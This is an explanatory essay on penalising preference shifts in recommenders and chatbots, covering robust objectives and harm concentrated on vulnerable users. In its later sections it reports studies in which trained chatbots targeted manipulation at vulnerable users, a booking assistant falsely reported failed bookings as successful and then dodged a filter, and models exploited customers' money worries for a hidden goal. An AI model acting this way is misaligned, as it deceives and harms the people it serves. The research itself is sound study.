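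The kind of bias a designer assumes may matter more than how biased people are. *Human irrationality* compared inference using the correct model of a person's bias with inference that always assumed noisy rationality. Using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the differences between biases did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a better one. An observer who assumes she is roughly rational concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good.

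The designer may see no sign in the output that this has happened. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the inferred reward is still well defined under a wrong model of behaviour, but may not be the person's actual reward.

### A choice between two policies

Since designers can't remove all of these errors, some researchers have looked for objectives that still work reasonably well when the model is wrong. A small example shows what designers give up by being this cautious. Suppose a platform must choose between two policies without knowing which of two preference-dynamics models is true. Policy A earns 10 and shifts preferences by 0 under the first model and 0.3 under the second. Policy B earns 8 and shifts them by 0 under the first and 0.05 under the second. The penalty weight is 20.

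| | Score if the first model is true | Score if the second model is true |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 10 − 20 × 0.3 = 4 |
| Policy B | 8 | 8 − 20 × 0.05 = 7 |

A designer who looks only at the worst case chooses B, because its lowest score is 7 and A's is 4. A designer who averages the scores, with credence p in the second model, compares 10 − 6p for A with 8 − p for B and chooses B only if p is more than 40%. B scores 2 points less than A if the first model is true and 3 points more if the second is true.

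### Several baselines at once

The shift penalty in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* uses its two baselines as a hedge. It is meant to keep preference shifts close to a list of "safe shifts", changes that the designer has some reason to trust. The paper acknowledges that no such list will be complete, so the penalty will sometimes discourage harmless policies.

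Using two baselines makes the penalty less sensitive to either one. Suppose a user's interest in politics starts at 0.2 and would rise to 0.3 under random recommendations, and the penalty is the sum of the distances from these two values. If her interest ends up anywhere between them, the penalty is 0.1, so it doesn't favor any point in this range. If her interest ends up at 0.5, the penalty is 0.5.

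The study's results show why a second baseline is useful. The learned model badly underestimated how far its unpenalised recommender departed from the random baseline, but it estimated the departure from initial preferences at 7.3, close to the true figure of 7.6. The initial-preferences baseline, though cruder, would therefore have given the better warning, presumably because it doesn't require predicting how users' preferences would have changed under random recommendations.

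Using two baselines doesn't help when they share an error. For example, if the model of preference change leaves out friends, it may miss the influence that friends pass on, whichever baseline the designer uses.

### Planning for the worst model

A designer can choose a set of models instead of several baselines, and pick the policy whose worst result across them is best. Statisticians have studied this approach for "performative" predictions, which change the thing they predict. A bank's credit scores, for instance, may change how people manage their money. The designer needs a model of how people will respond to each possible system, which is similar to a preference-dynamics model.

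In *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, Xue and Sun (2024) start with a best guess at this model and optimise for the worst case among the models close to it. They prove guarantees for when the best guess is wrong, and their experiments suggest that the method can do better than trusting that guess.

Designing for the worst case in a set of models only protects against errors that the set includes. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) distinguishes statistical error, which comes from limited data, from misspecification error, which arises when no version of the assumed model is true. If a designer creates the set by varying the numbers in a model that leaves out the influence of friends, every model in the set will leave it out too. *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (2023) defends the use of imperfect models but warns that highly misspecified ones can lead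 to unfairness and poor decisions.

The size of the set is also hard to choose. Economic models of choice usually assume a convenient distribution for the random shocks that affect people's decisions. Economists rely on this assumption both to infer people's preferences from their choices and to predict what people will do under a new policy, but data often can't test it. In *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, Christensen and Connault (2019) therefore calculate the smallest and largest predictions possible when the true distribution can differ from the assumed one by up to a given distance. As the permitted distance grows, the range widens until it covers everything the rest of the model allows.

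A designer can use the worst case by asking how wrong the model would have to be to change the decision, then judging whether an error of that size is believable. In the two-policy example, B scores higher whenever A shifts preferences by over 0.1 more than B does, so the designer doesn't need to know whether the true difference is 0.15 or 0.4.

### Staying close to the data

Another approach is to distrust the model most where it has the least data. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) applies this idea to rewards in general, aiming to weaken learning wherever the estimated reward is likely to be far from the true one. It measures the error in the situations that the system's own policy leads to. This is the right place to measure it because optimisation tends to lead the system to situations where the model is wrong.

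When penalizing preference shifts, the designer could add a safety margin that grows with the model's uncertainty. Suppose the model predicts that a familiar policy will shift preferences by 0.10, give or take 0.02, and that an unusual one will shift them by 0.05, give or take 0.20. Without a margin, the unusual policy gets the smaller penalty. Using the upper end of each range raises the figures to 0.12 and 0.25, so the familiar policy gets the smaller penalty.

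The margin's reliability depends on how well uncertainty is estimated. If a model leaves out something that never varied in its training data, its predictions can be wrong even when its estimated uncertainty is low. A harmful policy can also look safe because the data come from years of using it. If a platform has always served content that gradually makes people angrier, staying close to the data means continuing to serve it. This design therefore protects people from unfamiliar kinds of influence, so the baseline has to address the familiar ones.

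### Limits on the speed and amount of change

*Constructive Alignment*, the 2026 proposal by Kanwal and Tran, treats influence on preferences as normal and tries to limit how much of it a system may have. At each step *t*, let Δ(*t*) be the distance between a person's expected preferences under the system and under a baseline policy. The system must satisfy two conditions:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(*t*) ≤ δ_max at every step.

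The first condition limits total influence. The formula for the second limits the size of the gap at each moment, although Kanwal and Tran present it as a limit on the speed of change. If δ_max is 0.3, a recommender can open a gap of 0.3 on the first day. A speed limit would restrict how much the gap can grow from one step to the next.

The budget is also strict about lasting changes, even small ones. A gap of 0.05 that lasts for 100 steps uses 5 units, the same as a gap of 0.5 that lasts for 10. This is reasonable if the worry is permanent manipulation. But if an AI trainer helps Diana discover that she loves exercise, the gap may never close, in which case it will eventually exceed any budget.

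Because the formula compares expected preferences, opposite changes can cancel out. If a system is equally likely to push someone to the left or to the right by the same amount, her expected preferences don't change and the measured gap is zero.

Even so, a genuine speed limit would give designers time to notice their mistakes. Suppose the limit is 0.01 a week and the platform surveys its users every four weeks. If the model underestimates every shift by a factor of three, the true shift can reach 0.12 before the next survey, instead of the intended 0.04. That is probably not a disaster, but the same error could do much more damage in a month without a limit.

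Kanwal and Tran leave the budget, the cap, the measure of distance and the baseline for others to choose. They suggest that the baseline should depend on the setting. For example, one might compare an educational system with a human tutor. They also propose a separate rule against increasing factual errors in the beliefs that shape people's preferences. This rule would count against Bob's conspiracy videos even if the model underestimated their effect on his tastes, but somebody has to decide which beliefs are errors.

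### A veto for every possible self

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that avoids choosing between a person's present, future and baseline preferences. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if every self that the person might become would prefer it, or be indifferent, to a world without the system:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_inaction), for every reachable preference state θ.

Here EU_θ is the expected total reward when the same self scores every step. The full rule, ParetoUD, also requires that no other policy meeting the condition above be better for one self and at least as good for all the others. Carroll and colleagues show that the seven other objectives they examined, including the natural-shifts objective and the hard constraint, can each leave some possible self worse off than if the system didn't exist.

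Ten steps of doing nothing are worth 100 to Bob's ordinary self and −1,000 to his conspiracy-minded self. Replacing one of those steps with a conspiracy video changes the totals to −10 and −800. His ordinary self prefers no video, so the system must do nothing.

Kanwal and Tran criticise the rule as trivial because inaction always passes, so the rule would often recommend it. That criticism is fair in Bob's case, but inaction fails whenever all the selves prefer the same alternative. Suppose the system could also show Bob the local news, which his ordinary self scores at 12 and his other self at −90. Both selves prefer this to nothing, which they score at 10 and −100 respectively. Inaction would then fail the rule, and showing him the news at every step would pass.

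ParetoUD requires less of a preference-dynamics model in one respect, because every possible self has the same veto, however unlikely it is. But the designer still has to predict what will happen under each policy and list all the selves the person could become. A self left off the list loses its veto, and if the list includes an impossible self who hates everything the system does, no useful policy will pass. More persuasive systems can presumably create more kinds of self, which would make the rule stricter where it is most needed.

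### When only inaction looks safe

The main objection to all of these cautious designs is that with enough uncertainty, the only safe choice is to do nothing. Suppose the platform considers a third model, in which both A and B shift preferences by 0.6. The penalty is then 12, so A scores −2 and B scores −4. Doing nothing earns 0 and has no penalty because it is the baseline, so it scores 0 under every model. A designer who plans for the worst case will therefore switch the recommender off, even if the third model is almost certainly false.

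One reply is to weight each model's score by its probability. If the third model has a credence of 1% and the other two share the rest equally, B scores about 7.4 on average, A about 6.9 and inaction 0. Averaging keeps a far-fetched model from determining which action is chosen, but it requires credences, and the data may not be enough to estimate them.

Designers can also try to reduce the uncertainty. Suppose the first two models are the only possibilities and are equally likely. Without further information, B is best, with an average score of 7.5. If the platform could find out which model is true before choosing, it would pick A half the time and B half the time, for an average of 8.5. A small, closely watched trial that identified the true model would therefore be worthwhile if it lowered the score by less than 1 point. But testing may never reveal some errors, such as a wrong assumption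 about random shocks, and a trial also influences the people who take part.

Inaction may also be less safe than a penalty makes it appear. If the penalty uses inaction as its baseline, the shift from inaction is zero by definition, whatever happens to people who are left alone. Kanwal and Tran concede that this baseline is inadequate when someone's preferences are already developing in a harmful direction, as with addiction. They suggest that a system unsure of what someone wants should favour actions that keep that person's options open, which is often more useful than doing nothing. They would also make the rules stricter for systems with more influence, so a tool with weak, short-lived effects could use a simpler model.

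Carroll and colleagues partly accept the objection. They say that if every useful policy would make some possible self worse off, it may be worth asking whether anyone should build the system at all. This is a good question about a feed that turns people into conspiracy theorists, but it is harder to accept for a tutor or a therapist, whom people often seek out because they want to change. They note that their framework can't directly express a wish to be influenced, and suggest that people could score changes in their own preferences as well as events in the world. Diana might then approve of the nudges when she signs up for the trainer, even though she knows she won't want them when she is on the sofa.

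## Models of the average person and people who are unusually easy to influence

A preference-dynamics model can predict the average shift in preferences correctly and still miss serious harm to a few people. Suppose one recommender shifts the preferences of 2% of its users by 5 units and doesn't affect the rest, while another shifts every user's preferences by 0.1 units. The average shift is 0.1 units in both cases, so a penalty based on the average would be the same for both.

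| | Average shift | Average squared shift | Average among the most affected 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of users shift by 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| All users shift by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Squaring makes one shift of 5 count as much as 2,500 shifts of 0.1. Averaging over the most affected 2% of users works well here, but the designer has to guess how concentrated the harm will be. If the recommender shifted only 0.2% of users by 5 units, the average among the most affected 2% would be 0.5. Both measures also penalise large changes that are good for people, as when a tutor turns one pupil in fifty into a keen mathematician.

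Neither measure helps if the model predicts the same response for everybody. A model that has learned only the average predicts a shift of 0.1 for each user, so the predicted average squared shift is 0.01 even for the first recommender. To do better, the designer needs to know about susceptibility, which is how strongly a given person's preferences respond to a given kind of influence.

### Counting the people a system harms

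Suppose a platform gives a chatbot to a random half of its users, and 90% of people do well with it and 90% do well without it. As with the conspiracy videos, even a perfect experiment can't show how many people the system changed. The chatbot might affect nobody, or it might harm 10% of people and help a different 10%. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that if a share *p* of people do well with the system and a share *q* do well without it, the share it harms can lie anywhere between

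max(0, *q* − *p*) and min(*q*, 1 − *p*).

In this example the range is 0 to 10%.

As with the documentary notification, personal data can narrow the range. Suppose the chatbot's users fall into three groups.

| Group | Do well with the chatbot | Do well without it | Share of the group harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prone to delusions (10% of users) | 30% | 90% | 60% to 70% |
| Isolated (10% of users) | 70% | 10% | 0% to 10% |
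| Everyone else (80% of users) | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The overall figures are still 90% and 90%, but the chatbot now harms between 6% and 8% of users. The worst-affected 2% might have lost nothing before, but the platform now knows that all of them go from doing well to doing badly, since at least 6% of users do.

The platform could respond by withholding the chatbot from people prone to delusions. By the same calculation, at most 2% of users would then do badly but would have done well under the opposite decision. Kallus shows that this uncertainty is typical. When a platform gives each group the option that is better for it on average, the data can never prove that somebody got the wrong option, and can rule it out only in special cases.

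*Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) studies how dividing people into groups tightens the limits on the share harmed, also called the *treatment harm rate*. Smaller groups give tighter limits in principle, but they also make the estimates noisier.

The approach also works for outcomes on a scale. If 30% of people score below 4 out of 10 for wellbeing with the chatbot and 20% score below 4 without it, the chatbot must have lowered the scores of at least 10%. In *Path-specific harm decomposition*, Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) calculate separate limits for the harm a treatment does directly and the harm it does through some intermediate effect. In one of their examples, the direct effect harms half the population and the indirect effect harms the other half, but the two effects cancel out for each person, so nobody ends up worse off. A designer who blocked only the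 indirect effect, as a path-specific objective might, would leave half the population worse off than with no treatment.

### The 2% experiment

Williams and Carroll gave an early demonstration that training can concentrate harm on a few people. They trained chatbots on simulated approval, and the chatbots learned to manipulate only the vulnerable users, even when these were 2% of the total. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, and had it act as a therapist to simulated clients with problems such as gambling, drinking or theft. The clients' written profiles described the vulnerable ones as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

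Another copy of the model played the clients and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. Vulnerable clients gave high ratings to replies that encouraged what they were tempted to do. In each round, the researchers collected new conversations, then trained the chatbot to imitate the best-rated sixteenth and avoid the worst-rated sixteenth.

Williams and Carroll suspected that the word "gullible" made vulnerable clients too easy to recognise, so they tried other cues, with equal numbers of vulnerable and ordinary clients.

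- In one version, the profiles differed only in the client's favourite colour, which was red for vulnerable clients and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to target the vulnerable clients even faster than before, possibly because describing someone as gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful.
- In another, there was no profile and the clients' messages differed only subtly. The chatbot struggled to tell them apart after one message but had no trouble after two.
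- When all clients opened with identical messages, the chatbot had to work out who was vulnerable from their later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable clients and 20% of those with others.

The rarer vulnerable people are, the stronger a cue has to be. Suppose encouragement earns the chatbot 1 point with a vulnerable client and loses it 1 point with anyone else. Encouragement then raises the chatbot's expected score only if the client is more likely than not to be vulnerable. If half of all clients are vulnerable, any cue that is more common among vulnerable clients is enough. If only 2% are, the cue has to be more than 49 times as common among vulnerable clients as among the rest. A written profile or a long chat history can easily be that informative.

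Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. The researchers also used a second language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, though none of the four versions they tried was consistently the best. But it backfired with a booking assistant. The assistant learned to tell customers that failed bookings had succeeded when trained without the filter, but adding the filter led it to talk them out of booking instead, which was harder for the second model to detect.

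Standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not detect the problem either. With 2% of clients vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original. These tests average over ordinary prompts, so they miss harm concentrated in a few people for the same reason that a measure of average shift does.

The clients were all simulated, and the simulation made vulnerable people reward harmful advice. Williams and Carroll argue that the problem can arise even if only a small minority of real users do the same. There is some evidence of this in Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues rated for signs of distorted beliefs and values. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion. They also did so when they had apparently adopted a false belief, but not when they had acted against their own values and regretted it. However,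 when the researchers selected replies using a model trained on broader preferences for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the share of replies with this potential hardly changed. Raw user approval therefore seems to be a riskier training signal than these broader preferences.

### When the system cannot see who is vulnerable

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether hiding information about users, so that a system can't identify whom to target, would solve the problem. They used a small chatbot trained to comfort simulated users, and varied the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong from zero to a half. They then gave the chatbot 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other Reddit users had judged half of these posters to be at fault.

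The original chatbot sided with 34% of the posters who were at fault, without naming anything they had done wrong. Training without validation-seekers left this figure unchanged. When validation-seekers were included, the figure rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10 points added to their share. The chatbot still distinguished between posters who were at fault and those who weren't, but it had become more likely to side with either group. Asking the chatbot to tell them if they were wrong gave posters almost no protection. The rise was 11 points for those who asked and 13 points for those who didn't.

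This happened even when validation-seekers were a minority, probably because siding with the other users reduced the chatbot's reward so little. The chatbot rarely challenged those other users during training, so it rarely learned that they might have preferred being challenged.

When Zhang and colleagues told the chatbot each user's goal during training, it mostly learned to target the users who wanted validation. It sided with them at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and sided with other posters at fault less often than the original chatbot did. Hiding who was vulnerable had therefore spread the harm to everybody, including people who had asked for the opposite of validation, rather than removing it. Harm spread across all users does at least show up in an average, if somebody measures the right thing. Standard tests of flattery and empathy again showed no clear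 change.

Some systems exploit vulnerable people without being specially trained to. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 language models advise a company's customers. In one scenario, an airline customer choosing between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund mentions that money is extremely tight. With no further instructions, the model recommended the refund every time. When the airline secretly told it to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's money troubles as a reason to take the voucher.

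The researchers tested whether models targeted vulnerable customers by comparing pairs of messages that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now". Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or money worries to push the hidden goal. Across the nine open models, the share of replies that used the customer's situation against them was 6.7 percentage points higher when the customer disclosed distress than in the matched message, and 10.4 points higher when the customer disclosed money worries. In the newest Gemini model tested, the increases were 19.4 and 21.6 points.

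Two recent GPT models showed no significant targeting. GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the hidden goal, while GPT-5.4-mini pushed it fairly often but exploited customers with money worries less than those without. A model that understands vulnerable people therefore doesn't necessarily exploit them. Jiang and colleagues measured only what the assistants wrote, so their results don't show how many customers would have followed the advice.

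### How many people show signs of harm

Companies have begun to publish figures on how common dependence and distorted beliefs are among their users. For *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI defined several problems, had outside clinicians review the definitions, and looked for matching signs in real conversations. Sharma and colleagues got their figures by having a language model rate Claude conversations from one week in December 2025.

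| Sign | How common | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot | 0.15% of users in a week, 0.03% of messages | OpenAI |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% of users in a week, 0.01% of messages | OpenAI |
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% of conversations | Sharma and colleagues |
| Evidence that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% of conversations | Sharma and colleagues |
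| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% of conversations | Sharma and colleagues |

These small percentages represent many people. The newsletter Platformer calculated from OpenAI's figures that, of the 800 million people using ChatGPT each week, about 1.2 million had a potentially unhealthy attachment and 560,000 showed signs of psychosis or mania. The rates also vary widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

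The rows aren't directly comparable, because a share of users is different from a share of conversations. Weekly figures also don't show how many people are affected over a longer period. The share over a year would range from 0.15%, if the same users show signs of attachment every week, to 7.8%, if different users do so each week.

Detecting rare problems is also difficult. OpenAI warns that it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases. Suppose 0.15% of users are unhealthily attached, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. Only about 12% of the people it flags are unhealthily attached, and the apparent rate is 1.1%. Missed cases lower the estimate. For instance, the screening step that Sharma and colleagues used discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

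*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared existing questionnaires on AI dependence with young adults' own accounts and found that the two often didn't match. On average, participants disagreed with the statements that were supposed to indicate dependence.

Case reports give more detail about individuals but can't show how common a problem is. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 reports, about half from the people concerned and half from others. Delusions featured in 102 of them. According to the reports, the chatbot validated the person's beliefs in 59 cases and challenged them in 3. People with bad experiences are presumably much more likely to send in a report, so the 55% rate of delusions can't be generalized to all users.

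None of these figures measures susceptibility. Someone with psychosis may show signs of it whatever the chatbot does, and a lonely person may become attached to a chatbot because of the loneliness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence on chatbots and mental health as limited, with small samples and a lack of long-term studies. Experiments that report average effects can't easily supply the missing evidence, since a trial of 1,000 people would include only one or two with the level of attachment that OpenAI describes.

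### Whether to model susceptibility

A model of each person's susceptibility would make a shift penalty much more accurate. Suppose a series of videos would shift the preferences of 2% of users by 5 units each and wouldn't affect the other 98%. Showing the videos to a susceptible user would bring in 10 units of engagement, and the penalty is 3 for each unit of predicted shift. A model of the average user predicts a shift of 0.1, so the penalty is 0.3 and the recommender shows the susceptible user the videos. A model that identifies the user as susceptible predicts a shift of 5, so the penalty is 15 and the recommender doesn't show them. The personalised model is also better for the other 98% of users, because it doesn't penalise influence that doesn't happen.

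A designer could avoid using personal data by treating everyone as susceptible, but the penalty would then be 15 for every user. This would protect a few people by withholding the videos from everyone, as planning for the worst model does.

There is some evidence that knowing about a person's situation helps a system protect them. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about warning signs from earlier conversations. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In deliberately difficult tests with warning signs spread across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In ordinary chats, people had no meaningful preference between responses written with and without the notes. OpenAI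 ran these tests internally, and they measured responses rather than what happened to users.

However, a model of susceptibility needs intimate data, such as whether someone is lonely, short of money or mentally ill. An optimiser can also use the model to choose whom to target. The videos in the example bring in 10 units of engagement from a susceptible user, so a system that can recognise such users can get the most engagement by influencing the people the model was meant to protect. An accurate and large enough penalty outweighs this gain. If the penalty misses some kind of influence, or a later owner removes it, the same information makes the system more harmful than one with only a model of the average person.

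Designers could let the penalty use the estimate of susceptibility but hide the estimate from the recommender. This precaution is sensible but probably weak. Because the penalty is part of the reward, the recommender can learn which users bring large penalties, and the colour experiment suggests that it could recognise them by almost any trait that correlates with susceptibility. The results of Zhang and colleagues also suggest that a system that really can't tell people apart may treat everyone worse.

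Susceptibility may also not be a stable trait. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that people's responses to manipulative messages depended on the framing and the situation, with appeals to authority and emotion having the strongest effects. A person who resists political videos may still give in to a chatbot that flatters her, or may become easier to influence after a bereavement. A score based on her behaviour last year would miss this. Jiang and colleagues found a similar limit in detectors trained to recognise replies that exploit a customer's situation. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the detectors scored 84 when trained on all four kinds of situation, and 73 on a kind left out of training.

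If only 12% of the people a system flags are at risk, any precaution it takes with them should do very little harm to the 88% flagged by mistake. Suggesting a break or leaving flagged people's ratings out of the training data would meet this standard, but refusing to discuss politics with them would not.

Modelling susceptibility seems easiest to justify for brief records of acute risk that only a safeguard can use, and hardest to justify for a permanent score available to a system trained on engagement. Safety summaries resemble such brief records. They currently cover self-harm and harm to others, which have fairly clear warning signs, but not gradual changes in what a person wants.
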